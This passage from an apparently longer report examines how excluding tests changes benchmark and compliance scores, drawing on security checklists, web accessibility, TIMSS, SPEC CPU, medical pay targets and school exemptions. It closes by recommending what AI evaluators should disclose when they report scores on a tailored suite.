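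| unknown | The tool could not interpret the result | Counts against the system |
| notapplicable | The rule concerns something the system lacks, such as an optional feature that nobody installed | Left out |
| notchecked | The tool did not evaluate the rule, for example because it has no check for it | Left out |
| notselected | The checklist in use does not include the rule | Left out |
| informational | The rule only collects information | Left out |

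The score drops if a tool tries to check a rule and fails, but not if the tool has no way to check that rule, even though in both cases nobody knows whether the setting is secure. A basic tool can therefore give a higher score than a thorough one because it checks fewer rules.

The score can be calculated in four ways, all of which leave out the same four results. The default model averages the rules within each group and then averages the groups, using any weights the checklist's author has set. The flat model adds up the weights of the rules that passed and can report this beside the maximum possible total. A third model does the same but counts every nonzero weight as one. The absolute model gives 1 if every counted rule passes and 0 otherwise.

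Suppose a checklist has 20 equally weighted rules in a single group. A computer passes 12 and fails two, and one check ends in an error. Two rules are not applicable, two are not checked and one is not selected. The score covers 15 rules, of which the computer passed 12, or 80%. Here are the results of counting the omitted rules in other ways:

| Treatment of omitted rules | Passes | Rules counted | Score |
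|---|---|---|---|
| XCCDF's usual treatment | 12 | 15 | 80.0% |
| Leave out only the two that are not applicable, and count the other three as failures | 12 | 18 | 66.7% |
| Count all five as failures | 12 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Count all five as passes | 17 | 20 | 85.0% |

The second row is most useful to an auditor who accepts that two rules don't apply but won't give credit for the three untested rules.

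An organisation could also raise the score without changing any settings. If it deselected the two failed rules, the score would rise to 12 of 13, or 92.3%. If it then switched to a tool with no check for the rule that caused the error, the score would be 100%, and the absolute model would give 1 instead of 0. That model would give 1 even if someone excluded every rule, because the score and the maximum would both be zero.

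Removing a rule can change the score much more under the default model than when all rules count equally. Suppose one group has two rules, of which the computer passes one, and another has 20 rules, of which it passes ten. The groups have equal weight, so the score is 50%. If someone deselects the failed rule in the small group, that group's score rises to 100% and the total to 75%. If all rules counted equally, the same change would raise the total only from 50% to 52.4%. An auditor therefore needs to know which group a missing rule came from as well as how many rules are missing.

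Waltermire and colleagues warn that flat scores for different computers may not be comparable, because the maximum score depends on which rules apply to each computer. Their sample report gives one computer a default score of 67.5 and an absolute score of 0. Readers who see both scores are less likely to mistake a good average for full compliance.

### Records of tailoring and overrides

XCCDF lets organisations tailor a checklist because the checklist's author cannot know every local need. An organisation can record its changes in a separate file, leaving the original untouched. Results produced with that file must identify it, so an auditor with access to both the results and the file can see which rules the organisation deselected.

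But the record can be incomplete, because the organisation doesn't have to explain why it deselected a rule. The results must list every selected rule but can omit deselected ones. A tailored version can even take the original's identifier and hide the original. An auditor who recognises the identifier may assume that the organisation used the standard version unless they notice the reference to the tailoring file.

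The rules for changing an individual result are stricter. An auditor can override a result that the tool got wrong, such as a failure caused by a setting that was more secure than the check expected. The record must contain the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and the name of the person who approved the change. An override invalidates any digital signature already on the results.

Changing a failure to a pass after a test is therefore harder than deselecting the rule before the next test. Changing the result leaves a named person responsible, but deselecting the rule may leave only a missing row. Both decisions need the same kind of record because either can remove a failure from the score.

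### Web pages with nothing to test

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes guidelines for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. Its *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current version, contains success criteria that do not depend on any particular technology. One requires captions for recorded video. To claim one of the three levels of conformance, a page must satisfy every criterion at that level and below.

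A web page satisfies a WCAG criterion if it has nothing the criterion applies to. The British Department for Education gives the example of a website without audio or video, which satisfies the criteria for audio and video. W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report* describes the same rule for whole sites.

A web page satisfies any WCAG success criterion that doesn't apply to its content, because W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* treats a criterion as a statement that is either true or false, with no third value for "doesn't apply". For example, "every video on this page has captions" is false only if the page has a video without captions, so it is true of a page with no videos.

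Counting inapplicable criteria as satisfied, rather than leaving them out, changes a page's percentage score but not whether it fully conforms, because full conformance requires it to satisfy every applicable criterion either way. Suppose a page is assessed against 50 criteria, ten of which concern video. The page has no video and meets 36 of the other 40. Leaving out the video criteria gives 90%, while counting them as satisfied gives 92%. If inapplicable criteria count as satisfied, a page with very little content could score well even if it handled most of that content badly.

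The owner of a site with uncaptioned videos can satisfy the criterion by deleting them. This may help nobody, since it removes the videos along with the barrier. But the owner's claim to meet the criterion is true, and anyone who opens the page can see that the videos are gone.

### "Inapplicable" and "not applicable" in accessibility testing

W3C also publishes test rules, which are detailed procedures for finding particular failures. A rule is "inapplicable" when the page contains nothing the rule is designed to check. This result does not show whether the page satisfies the criterion behind the rule.

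For example, one criterion requires pictures to have a text alternative, so that a blind person's software can read out a description. A test rule might examine only images added with HTML's standard image tag. If a page draws its charts with a script instead, the rule is inapplicable, but the page still fails the criterion if the charts have no description.

According to W3C's *About WCAG 2 Test Rules*, passing a test rule means only that the rule found no failure. For example, a rule about tables might check that a cell has a header but not whether the header makes sense. Someone who reported the total of passed and inapplicable rules as compliance would be treating a lack of evidence as success.

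Suppliers use "not applicable" in a third sense. Many complete a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form on which they describe how well a product meets each criterion. They can answer "not applicable" if they consider a criterion irrelevant to the product. The form also allows "supports" when a product has no relevant content, in line with WCAG's rule. Two suppliers whose products have no audio could therefore give different answers about captions, and a count of "supports" answers would favour the supplier that gave that answer.

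Buyers often can't inspect the product before they read the form, which is the main risk with the supplier's answer. A supplier of training software might mark the captions criterion "not applicable" because its basic version contains no videos, even though customers can upload their own. A buyer should ask for a short explanation of each "not applicable" answer and try the feature in a demonstration.

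### Which rules prevent a supplier from hiding a failure

The schemes give different people the power to exclude a test:

| Scheme | Who excludes a test | Evidence required | Effect on the result | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | The laboratory, or the suite's maintainers if the test is defective | The language standard and the compiler's behavior | The compiler must pass the rest | Counts of inapplicable and withdrawn tests |
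| Jakarta EE | The specification's developers | A challenge, although a long deadlock can be enough | Every product must pass the rest | The challenge and the new exclude list |
| Vulkan | The driver's own list of features, or Khronos for a waiver | The list itself, or a bug report | An allowed result, equivalent to a pass | The certification and the waiver file, but no counts |
| XCCDF | The testing tool, or the organisation using the checklist | None for deselecting a rule | The rule drops out of the score | Whatever the organisation publishes |
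| WCAG | Whoever assesses the page | The absence of relevant content | The criterion counts as satisfied | The page itself |

Vulkan's feature list and Ada's precision limit offer the strongest protection against false declarations, because suppliers can avoid the tests only by withholding the feature from customers. This protection works when software can look up the declaration and the supplier must sell the same product that it tested. It would not stop a driver from detecting the test suite and behaving differently, and a competitor would have to discover that during the review.

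Public exclude lists, such as Java's list and Ada's withdrawn tests, prevent one supplier from calling a test defective just because its own product failed. They protect much less when many products share a fault, and Java's default for deadlocked disputes makes such a fault easier to hide. A maintainer who does not sell a competing product would help, as would a rule that keeps a disputed test in the suite, marked as such, until someone settles the dispute.

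Anyone can check whether WCAG's video requirements apply to a public page by seeing whether it contains a video. Buyers have to rely on the supplier's answer if the page is behind a login or they have not seen the product.

Waivers, SYCL's skipped tests and XCCDF's deselected rules depend most on trust, because each lets someone set aside a test that the product failed while leaving the feature in use. Khronos reduces the risk by requiring reasons and letting competitors examine them. XCCDF lets the organisation record a reason but doesn't require one, so a customer relying on the score should ask for the tailoring file and rescore the system on the original checklist.

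## Measured effects of exclusion in schools, medicine and computer performance testing

AI developers seldom publish results both with and without the tests they exclude, so it is hard to tell how much exclusion changes their scores. Researchers in other fields have had better data on the effects of excluding school tests, computer programs, patients and pupils. Doctors and schools can leave patients and pupils out of a percentage much as an evaluator leaves out a test.

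### School tests matched to each country's curriculum

TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests fourth- and eighth-grade pupils in dozens of countries. Countries teach topics in different orders, so some questions cover material that some pupils haven't studied. The organisers keep these questions on purpose. *Curriculum coverage and scale correlation on TIMSS 2003* quotes their explanation that a test limited to topics every country teaches would leave out too much.

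To find out whether this is unfair, the organisers carry out a Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis. Beaton and Gonzalez's *TIMSS Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis* describes the original version. A representative of each country identified the test items (questions) that the country's curriculum did not cover. For each country's list, the analysts then rescored every country without the listed items. Beaton and Gonzalez stress that the analysis was never meant to replace the full test. A country could not improve its official result by rejecting items.

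TIMSS (2024) reports the analysis for the 2023 tests. National coordinators, with help from curriculum experts, marked the items in their country's intended curriculum for the grade. If only some pupils studied a topic, an item counted when it applied to more than half of all pupils. Some decisions took judgment, as in France, which sets goals for three-year cycles rather than single grades.

The table shows how several countries' scores changed when the analysts scored each country on its own selection. TIMSS uses a scale with a midpoint of 500, originally set so that 100 points equalled one standard deviation among pupils. The last column shows how much the international average changed on the same selection.

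| Test and country | Items selected | Score on all items | Score on own selection | Change | Change in international average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 science, Singapore | 41 of 173 | 607 | 681 | +74 | +15 |
| Grade 4 science, Japan | 40 of 173 | 555 | 585 | +30 | +14 |
| Grade 4 science, Korea | 79 of 173 | 583 | 605 | +22 | +7 |
| Grade 4 science, England | 111 of 173 | 556 | 562 | +6 | +3 |
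| Grade 8 science, Japan | 72 of 212 | 557 | 576 | +19 | +9 |
| Grade 4 mathematics, Japan | 140 of 183 | 591 | 599 | +8 | 0 |
| Grade 4 mathematics, Singapore | 155 of 183 | 615 | 619 | +4 | 0 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, Morocco | 160 of 200 | 378 | 386 | +8 | +2 |

The examples above are mostly the larger effects. In eighth-grade mathematics, results changed by no more than one point for 27 of the 39 countries, and the largest change was eight points, for Morocco. Even in fourth-grade science, where the selections differed most, results changed by three points or less for over half of the participants.

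Singapore is the main exception. Its coordinator marked fewer than a quarter of the fourth-grade science items as covering what its pupils had been taught. Singapore led Korea by 79 points on those items, compared with 24 on the full test. If scale scores averaged in the same way as pass rates, Singapore would have scored roughly 584 on the 132 items its coordinator left out and Korea roughly 577, a lead of only about 7 points.

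Both scores are valid. The score of 681 better reflects how well Singapore's pupils have learned their own curriculum, while 607 better reflects how much they know of the science that TIMSS set out to cover. Reporting 681 as the result for fourth-grade science would inflate it, even though the coordinator had a good reason for every exclusion.

### Whether the rankings moved

TIMSS concludes that the choice of items usually has little effect on countries' relative performance. Most changes in rank fell within the margin of sampling error. An item that one country's pupils find hard because they haven't studied the material is often hard elsewhere too, so leaving it out also raises other countries' scores.

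In eighth-grade science, Japan and Singapore each scored 19 points higher on the 72 items Japan selected than on the full test, and the Palestinian Authority scored 22 points higher. Japan still ranked third, as it had on the full test.

Rankings changed when a selection was very small. On the 41 fourth-grade science items Singapore selected, Norway fell from 16th to 24th among the countries in the analysis, and Denmark from 22nd to 30th. Norway was four points ahead of the Czech Republic on the full test but 17 behind on Singapore's selection, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The top three countries kept their places.

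Close rankings could also change when far fewer items were omitted. Japan came fifth in fourth-grade mathematics, three points behind Korea and Hong Kong. It came third on the 77% of items that Japan selected.

All these comparisons use scores for every country on the same selection. AI leaderboards often mix results from different selections, and the TIMSS tables can also show how this affects rankings. If each country reported only the score on its own selection, Japan would rise from sixth to fourth in fourth-grade science, passing England and Türkiye. On Japan's selection, Türkiye would still be ahead of Japan by 593 points to 585, so Japan would pass Türkiye only because Türkiye had taken a harder set of items.

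### Why curriculum matching usually had little effect

The simplest explanation is that most countries left out few items. Nine countries judged every fourth-grade mathematics item relevant, and another 39 judged at least 75% of the items relevant.

Pupils may also be able to answer questions outside their curriculum. Some learn about animals or electricity at home, and others can work out an answer from what they know. A separate TIMSS report compares the topics that countries cover with their eighth-grade results. The education researcher Nicole Wernert, commenting on the findings for Australia in Teacher magazine's *Research news*, described the link between the number of topics covered and achievement as "extremely weak". This fits the small effects of exclusion, though a count of topics is little help in understanding a country like Singapore, where the particular items mattered a great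 deal.

Removing tests for a feature that an AI model lacks can raise its score more than the typical TIMSS result would suggest, even when the evaluator removes the same share of the suite. A pupil who has never studied magnets may still guess that a nail will stick to one, but a text-only model has no such advantage on image questions.

The coordinators also had little to gain, because their judgments about whether an item belonged to a curriculum did not change the official score. By contrast, an AI developer who chooses exclusions usually publishes the resulting score as the main one.

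In TIMSS, a coordinator can reject items but cannot add any, so a country gets no credit for topics it teaches that the test leaves out. The same limit applies to AI suites. If browser tasks are removed from a suite, a buyer still can't learn how well an agent handles the software it was built for unless the suite already tests that software.

### Partial use of SPEC CPU2000

Computer architects often measure a new processor design by running a standard set of programs on a simulated version of it. One such set, SPEC CPU2000, published by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), had a group of 12 programs that mainly use whole numbers (CINT2000) and another for calculations with fractions (CFP2000). The result for each program is a speedup, where 1.42 means that the new design runs the program 1.42 times as fast as the old one.

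Citron's *MisSPECulation* (2003) surveyed 173 papers from three leading conferences. Of the 115 that used SPEC's integer programs, only 23 ran all of them. At one conference in 2002, 16 of the 27 papers used CINT2000. Four ran every program, and only three explained their omissions.

Citron then estimated how the missing programs might have changed the claimed speedups. He based this on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster part can speed up a whole job:

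overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is the speedup of that share. Suppose a researcher runs half of a suite and finds a speedup of 1.42. If the other half originally took just as long and the new design doesn't speed it up, the speedup for the whole suite is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.42), or about 1.17.

The estimates for three published papers were of this size:

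| Claimed speedup | Estimate for the whole suite | Share of the claimed gain that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 1.43 | 1.13 | 70% |
| 1.76 | 1.15 | 80% |

The paper that claimed by far the largest speedup ranks second of the three in estimated speedup across the whole suite. The three estimates differ by only 0.03.

These figures are weaker evidence than the TIMSS results because nobody ran the missing programs, and Citron supplied their values statistically. He also chose which papers to recalculate, so the three cases show how large the effect could be but not how large it usually is.

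*The Use and Abuse of SPEC* (Hennessy, Citron and colleagues, 2003) records a panel discussion at which Citron presented updated counts. He showed that his estimates depended on what he assumed about the missing programs. If their speedups were similar to those in the paper, the overall result barely changed. The result fell if the new design slowed some of them down, and fell furthest if the design had no effect on any of them.

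Speedups therefore have no equivalent of the worst-case score. A missing program could run at half its old speed, or a tenth, in which case an estimate that assumes its speed is unchanged would be too high.

### Why researchers left programs out

By the time of the panel, Citron had data from seven conferences. On average, papers that used CINT2000 ran eight of its 12 programs. Papers that ran fewer programs tended to claim higher speedups. More than 80 papers with a partial suite gave no reason for the omissions. Another 30 did, most often that the missing programs were not relevant to the problem.

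Researchers who hid bad results would report higher speedups from fewer programs. But so would researchers who designed a technique for one kind of program and tested it mostly on that kind. Convenience also seems to have affected which programs researchers chose. The nine most popular programs were the nine for which they could get MinneSPEC, a set of smaller inputs that make simulations faster.

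The computer scientist David Patterson was suspicious of researchers who left programs out of the SPEC suite. SPEC's members had spent years deciding which programs belonged in it, and he thought researchers should not pick among them. Some researchers had told him that their results did not look good with every program included. The conference had rejected 80% of the papers it received that year, so a weaker result could easily keep a paper from being published.

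Gurindar Sohi, who defended the researchers, argued that no idea in computer architecture works equally well on everything. He compared the demand for full results to asking the maker of a cholesterol drug to test it on every other disease. He thought CFP2000 results would add little to a paper about predicting which way a program will branch and would only clutter its graphs. New compilers and simulators also fail on some programs for ordinary technical reasons. He guessed that 95% of researchers were not manipulating their data.

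Sohi is right that a technique for speeding up data compression is worth publishing even if it doesn't speed up chess programs. But his argument doesn't justify reporting the average speedup on compression programs as the speedup for the whole suite, just as the drug company in his comparison could not advertise its drug as a cure for every disease.

Researchers can also be mistaken when they exclude tests as irrelevant. Citron found that researchers who studied data caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, often ignored CFP2000 in favour of CINT2000. CFP2000 was the harder test for those papers, because its programs more often failed to find their data in the cache.

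Choosing programs at random would remove the bias, but the results might still mislead. Panda, Song and colleagues give this warning in *Wait of a Decade*, a study of SPEC CPU 2017, a later suite so large that researchers struggle to simulate all of it. When a suite contains a dozen very different programs and only a few are chosen, one unusual program can dominate their average.

Many AI suites have hundreds of tests, so leaving out four matters much less than leaving out four programs out of 12. The SPEC results apply better to AI reports that average a handful of whole benchmarks. A developer who leaves out the four benchmarks on which the model did worst and reports the average of the other eight is doing what Patterson feared.

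### "Benchmarking crimes" in computer security

Computer security researchers have the opposite measurement problem, because they report a number that should be low. A defence against hackers usually slows programs down, and this slowdown is called overhead. Leaving out the programs that slow down most makes the overhead look smaller.

van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, examined 50 papers on such defences from four leading conferences in 2010 and 2015. They use "crime" as a joke for any serious measurement fault and found no evidence of deliberate cheating. Two readers assessed each paper independently, and they disagreed about only eight of the 50.

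One survey checked papers for 22 faults, including using part of a suite without proper justification. Of the 42 papers to which that fault could apply, 28 (67%) had it. They made up four of nine papers from 2010 and 24 of 33 from 2015, but the samples were too small to show that the practice had become more common.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues were lenient about omissions with a technical reason. They accepted that a prototype built for C and C++ could not run SPEC's Fortran programs. Omitting these programs barely affected comparisons because papers in the field routinely left them out. The researchers also accepted leaving out C programs when a defence applied only to C++, since nobody would use it on C code. In both cases the omission depended on what the defence could do, and a reader could check this without seeing any results.

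The omissions they criticised were of several kinds:

- Four papers left out programs, apparently at random, without saying so.
- Four left out the floating-point programs. Many of these are written in C++ and make heavy use of operations that some defences slow down.
- Two mixed programs from different versions of the SPEC suite.
- Five listed the programs their defence supported, then measured only some of them without explaining the choice.

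Some papers wrongly stated that the programs they left out did not use the operations their defence changed. Readers of these papers at least knew that something was missing. An AI developer who wrongly labels a test inapplicable makes the same mistake, and readers can discover it only if they know which test it was.

van der Kouwe and colleagues did not rerun the missing programs, so the survey gives no average effect. It does show why the effect could be large. Within a single paper, the program with the most overhead often had at least ten times as much as the one with the least. A few programs, such as perlbench, often stood out.

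Suppose a defence slows nine programs by 4% each and a tenth by 60%. The geometric mean, the correct average for ratios like these, gives an overhead of about 8.6% for all ten programs. Leaving out the tenth cuts the reported overhead by more than half, to 4%, which is below the 5% that some researchers in the field treat as the maximum for a practical defence.

Removing one test from a suite of ten can't change a pass rate as much as that, because a test can only pass or fail. For AI systems, the example is more relevant to measures without an upper limit, such as running time or the cost estimates that led *SkillJuror* to exclude a task.

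Another part of the survey covers tests whose results are closer to a pass rate. Researchers often demonstrate a defence by attacking it through known security flaws chosen from a public database. Five of the surveyed papers had no systematic way of choosing the flaws. A defence that stops every attack its inventors selected gets a perfect score, even though the database contains many thousands of other flaws.

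### What SPEC allows people to call a SPEC result

SPEC lets people use parts of its suites but restricts what they can call the result. In an example from its fair use rules, updated in May 2026, a gaming society combines parts of two SPEC benchmarks into a single score. The society may publish the score as "GamePerfMark" but not as "SPECgame", because SPEC did not choose the parts or their weights.

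The testing software enforces some of this. According to the manual for SPEC CPU 2017, which SPEC lists for retirement in November 2026, a tester has to turn off the option for a reportable result before running a subset of the programs. Testers can still easily leave out a program, but they can't do so by accident and believe the result is official.

Researchers often can't meet all the conditions for an official result, for instance because the processor exists only in a simulator. SPEC allows them to publish their numbers if they make clear that the results do not comply. It suggests adding "(nc)" after the name of the measure. Diagrams, tables and abstracts must be clear on their own, since readers often see them without the rest of the paper.

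SPEC treats a figure as an estimate if the test broke any mandatory rule. For CPU 2017, SPEC allows estimates of speed if the publisher labels them, but no estimates of energy use.

Under similar rules, OpenAI could not have called a score on 477 tasks simply a SWE-bench Verified score. The score would have needed a label wherever it appeared, including in the chart, and not just in a footnote. The label would not show how much the exclusion changed the score, but it would stop readers from comparing the score directly with one for all 500 tasks.

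SPEC can enforce its rules because it owns its trademarks and has a procedure for penalising violations. Many AI suites are free to download, and some, like WebVoyager, have no active maintainer to enforce such rules.

### Patients whom English doctors could exclude

In 2004, the British government began to pay family doctors partly according to measures such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was below a set limit. Doctors could exclude a patient from the calculation for approved reasons, for example if the patient did not respond to repeated invitations, refused treatment or could not safely take the medicine.

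The exclusions protect patients as well as doctors. Without them, a doctor would lose money by accepting that a frail patient should not take another drug. But a doctor who failed to control a patient's blood pressure could hide the failure by finding a reason to exclude the patient.

In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008), Doran and colleagues studied how doctors in England used this power. The typical practice excluded 5.3% of its patients. Doctors excluded patients more often from targets for treatment and its results than from targets for routine checks. Doran and colleagues estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the payment scheme's total cost, and they found little sign of widespread abuse.

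Doctors may exclude more patients from treatment targets than from measurement targets for legitimate reasons, since many more patients have a good reason to avoid a drug than to avoid having their blood pressure measured. But the same pattern would appear if doctors excluded patients to hide failures, because treatment targets are harder to meet. Similarly, when an AI evaluator excludes mostly difficult tests, that pattern alone doesn't show whether the tests were inapplicable or were removed to hide failures.

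The share of patients a practice excludes limits how much excluding them could have raised its results. If a practice excludes 5.3% of its patients and 85% of the rest meet the target, counting every excluded patient as missing the target would lower the result by 4.5 points, to 80.5%.

Doctors also had less reason to keep excluding patients than AI developers have to keep excluding tests. The payment for each target stopped rising when a practice reached an upper threshold, so a practice above it gained nothing by excluding another patient who had missed the target. A developer competing for first place on a leaderboard, however, benefits from every additional point.

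### Pupils exempted from school tests

In the 1990s, American states began to rate schools by their pupils' test results. The rules usually exempted some pupils, such as those with certain disabilities, because an ordinary test might not fairly measure what they knew. Schools helped decide which pupils qualified, so a school could improve its rating by exempting pupils who were likely to fail.

Texas gave schools an unusually clear incentive to exempt pupils who were likely to fail. It rated schools partly by the pass rate in each of several groups of pupils, so a single weak group could hold down a whole school's rating. Suppose a school needs a 50% pass rate in a group of 100 pupils, and 48 pass. If the school exempts five who would have failed, the pass rate becomes 48 of 95, or 50.5%, and the school gets the higher rating.

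In *Tinkering toward Accolades* (2006), Cullen and Reback tested whether schools tried to raise their ratings by exempting pupils. They worked out which groups' exemptions would help each school's rating most, then compared changes in exemption rates across groups, schools and periods. The rates followed these incentives to some extent, which they should not have done if schools exempted pupils only because of their needs. Cullen and Reback describe the amount of strategic behavior as moderate.

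In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler studied pupils in several Florida counties before and after the state introduced a new test. Afterwards, schools became more likely to classify poorer pupils and pupils with low past scores as disabled, in categories that exempted them from the test. The change was concentrated in schools with many poor pupils.

Both studies measured changes in who took the test, not the resulting rise in pass rates. Their results are evidence that people use exclusions strategically, but an AI evaluator can't use them to work out how many points to subtract from a score. They do suggest that a developer's stated reasons for exclusions deserve more scrutiny if the exclusions become more common after a model starts to fail a certain kind of task, or when a competitor comes close.

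The studies also show that an exclusion can do harm even if the score misleads nobody. A child whom a school wrongly classifies as disabled may spend years in unsuitable classes. An AI developer who permanently drops a group of tests has less reason to fix the weakness those tests revealed.

### Why some effects were small and others large

The effect of removing items depends on both the share removed and the gap in results, which explains part of the difference. Both were large for Singapore in science. England left out 62 of 173 science items, more than a third, but its pupils did almost as well on those items as on the rest, so its score rose by only six points.

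Whoever chooses the exclusions can influence both quantities, especially if they know the results. A TIMSS coordinator had to compare items with a curriculum. A computer architect could see the speedup for each program before deciding which ones to publish. Schools did not know in advance which pupils would fail, but past scores gave them a good idea. Like the architect, an AI developer can often see every result.

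Higher stakes did not always lead to larger effects. The largest change in the TIMSS analysis was Singapore's 74 points, and its coordinator stood to gain nothing from it. English doctors had money at stake but excluded few patients. They had to record a reason from an approved list for each patient they excluded, and local health authorities could inspect the records. In computer architecture, reviewers accepted dozens of papers that gave no reason for their exclusions.

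None of these studies compared similar groups with and without audits, so they don't show whether audits kept the English exclusions low. The payment threshold may have mattered more, or most doctors may have been honest. A list of approved reasons offers less protection when the person who benefits is the one who decides whether a reason applies. Florida's schools also had official criteria for classifying a pupil as disabled, but the classifications still shifted after the new test began.

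AI developers who exclude tests from their own evaluations are more like the computer architects than the TIMSS coordinators, because they can see the results, they compete for attention, and outsiders seldom check their reasons. The small effects in most of the TIMSS tables are therefore a poor guide to how much developers' exclusions change results. A sound reason for each exclusion does not show that the developer would have applied the same rule to a test the model passed. AI benchmark audits that examine only failures have the same limitation.

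## How to report a tailored suite

If the evaluator publishes a few facts about a removal, readers can undo it or at least bound how much it could have changed a score. The evaluator already has most of these facts, because removing a test requires identifying it.

### What to disclose

| What to report | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The suite's name and exact version | Comparing scores from two sets of tests that share a name |
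| The number of tests in that version and the number counted | Taking a score on part of the suite for a score on all of it |
| The identity of each removed test | Assuming that two evaluators who removed equally many tests removed the same ones |
| The reason for each removal, with evidence | Accepting a failure as a missing feature or a defect |
| Who decided, when, and whether they had seen results | Mistaking exclusions chosen after a failure for blind ones |
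| Coverage | Treating full marks on a small selection as full marks on the suite |
| The score if every removed test counts as failed, and if every one counts as passed | Assuming that the removals made little difference |
| Each system's score on the tests that all of them took | Ranking a system higher because it took easier tests |
| Any runs discarded or repeated | Overlooking failures that disappeared from tests that still count |

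The version matters because some suites change while keeping their names. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the suites that AI companies named when they announced new models in 2025. Some announcements named a changing suite, such as LiveCodeBench, without a date, so the researchers had to infer the version from the model's release date and footnotes.

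NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second with smaller additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Removing tests also changes the suite, so the shortened suite needs its own label.

If a report names the removed tests, readers can work out which tests two systems have in common. Someone with better equipment can also run the missing tests, as OpenAI's list for GPT-4.1 made possible.

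Reporting the date of each exclusion shows whether it could have been made without knowing the results. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means documenting and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing. Exclusions listed in such a document can't depend on that evaluation's results. If evaluators remove any tests later, they should report the score before and after the removal.

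When the claim is that a system is capable, the most cautious score is the worst-case score, which counts every removed test as failed, but a claim that a model is harmless calls for counting them all as passed. Suppose a model correctly answers 30 of 90 questions about making chemical weapons, and its developer removed another ten. The reported rate is 33%, but the model would score 40% on all 100 questions if it could answer the ten. A developer can make a model look safer by removing questions it can answer, so a safety report should give the 40% figure.

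Low coverage can also result from good practice. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one part of a suite and to calculate the final score on another, typically 20% to 30% of the tests. If an evaluator counts only 50 tests from a suite of 200 and the system passes 40 of them, its pass rate is 80% and its worst-case score is 20%. The worst-case score is almost useless if the evaluator divided the tests at random, because the other 150 were probably no harder. The sampling margin, about 11 points either way, is then a better guide. Readers therefore need to know how the evaluator divided the suite, which NAAIMES tells evaluators to document.

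### Rules for laboratories and security audits

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a test report to include any "additions to, deviations, or exclusions from the method". If the method is to run a whole suite, the report must disclose any removed tests. The laboratory must also document each deviation, justify it technically, authorise it and get the customer to accept it.

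The last condition protects a customer who is buying an independent opinion. It is a weaker safeguard when the customer made the product, because a manufacturer will seldom object to dropping a test that its product fails. The clause on reports also doesn't require a worst-case score, so a laboratory could list every exclusion and leave readers to work out the effect.

ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, has a stricter rule for exclusions. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 security controls, such as keeping backups. To be certified, an organisation must list the controls it needs in a Statement of Applicability, explain why it needs them, and state whether it has put each one in place. The statement must also include the "justification for excluding any of the Annex A controls".

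This separates a control the organisation does not need from one it needs but has not yet put in place. AI evaluators could use the same distinction to separate inapplicable tests from failures. The organisation must also account for every control, whereas a user of an XCCDF security checklist can deselect a rule without giving a reason. The organisation writes its own justifications, but an auditor examines them before certification. Customers who see only the certificate don't learn which controls are missing.

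### What AI guidance requires

No AI guidance discussed here requires the full list above. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with advice from 23 experts, comes closest. It sets out what developers should publish in their model reports (also called system cards) about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers were concerned that some developers had significantly changed published benchmarks without clearly explaining how.

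Under STREAM's 28-criterion checklist, developers should report the number of test items, but need not give the number in the original suite. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), they should also disclose departures from a benchmark's standard method, which can include a different set of questions. The checklist therefore covers removed tests only indirectly. Developers need not report which tests they removed, who decided, or how the score would change if those tests counted. The checklist does include results under alternative conditions, where a developer could give the worst-case score.

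The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from the 2025 paper *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, is mainly for people who build suites for AI agents. They can use it to check that tasks are solvable and graders are accurate, and to report how any remaining flaws affect the results. This helps with defective tests, but it does little about an evaluator who later takes a sound suite and leaves out the tests that would not run.

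NIST AI 800-2, a draft guidance document published in January 2026, devotes one of its three main sections to analysing and reporting results, but NIST's announcement of the draft doesn't mention removed tests. The NAAIMES guide builds on the draft and treats the choice of items as part of the evaluation protocol. It tells evaluators to document problems they find during testing and to consider rerunning the affected parts, but it has no rule for reporting removed tests and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

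Some guidance encourages tailoring from the start. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method by which organisations assemble assessments to suit their own goals. An organisation that does this may have no original suite from which to calculate coverage, but it could publish the tests it considered and its reasons for choosing among them. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting removals by never including the difficult tests.

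### What developers have disclosed

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, and the researchers chose them because they were unusually detailed for the time. Even so, Anthropic's best-documented evaluation at least partly met only 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's best met five of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for the ProtocolQA test.

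ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a suite of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Google DeepMind used three parts of LAB-Bench, and Anthropic used the same three and one more. OpenAI used only ProtocolQA, and replaced its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. All three companies could say that they used LAB-Bench material, but no identical test was common to all three. Naming the parts at least lets readers see that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's tests overlap much more with each other than with OpenAI's.

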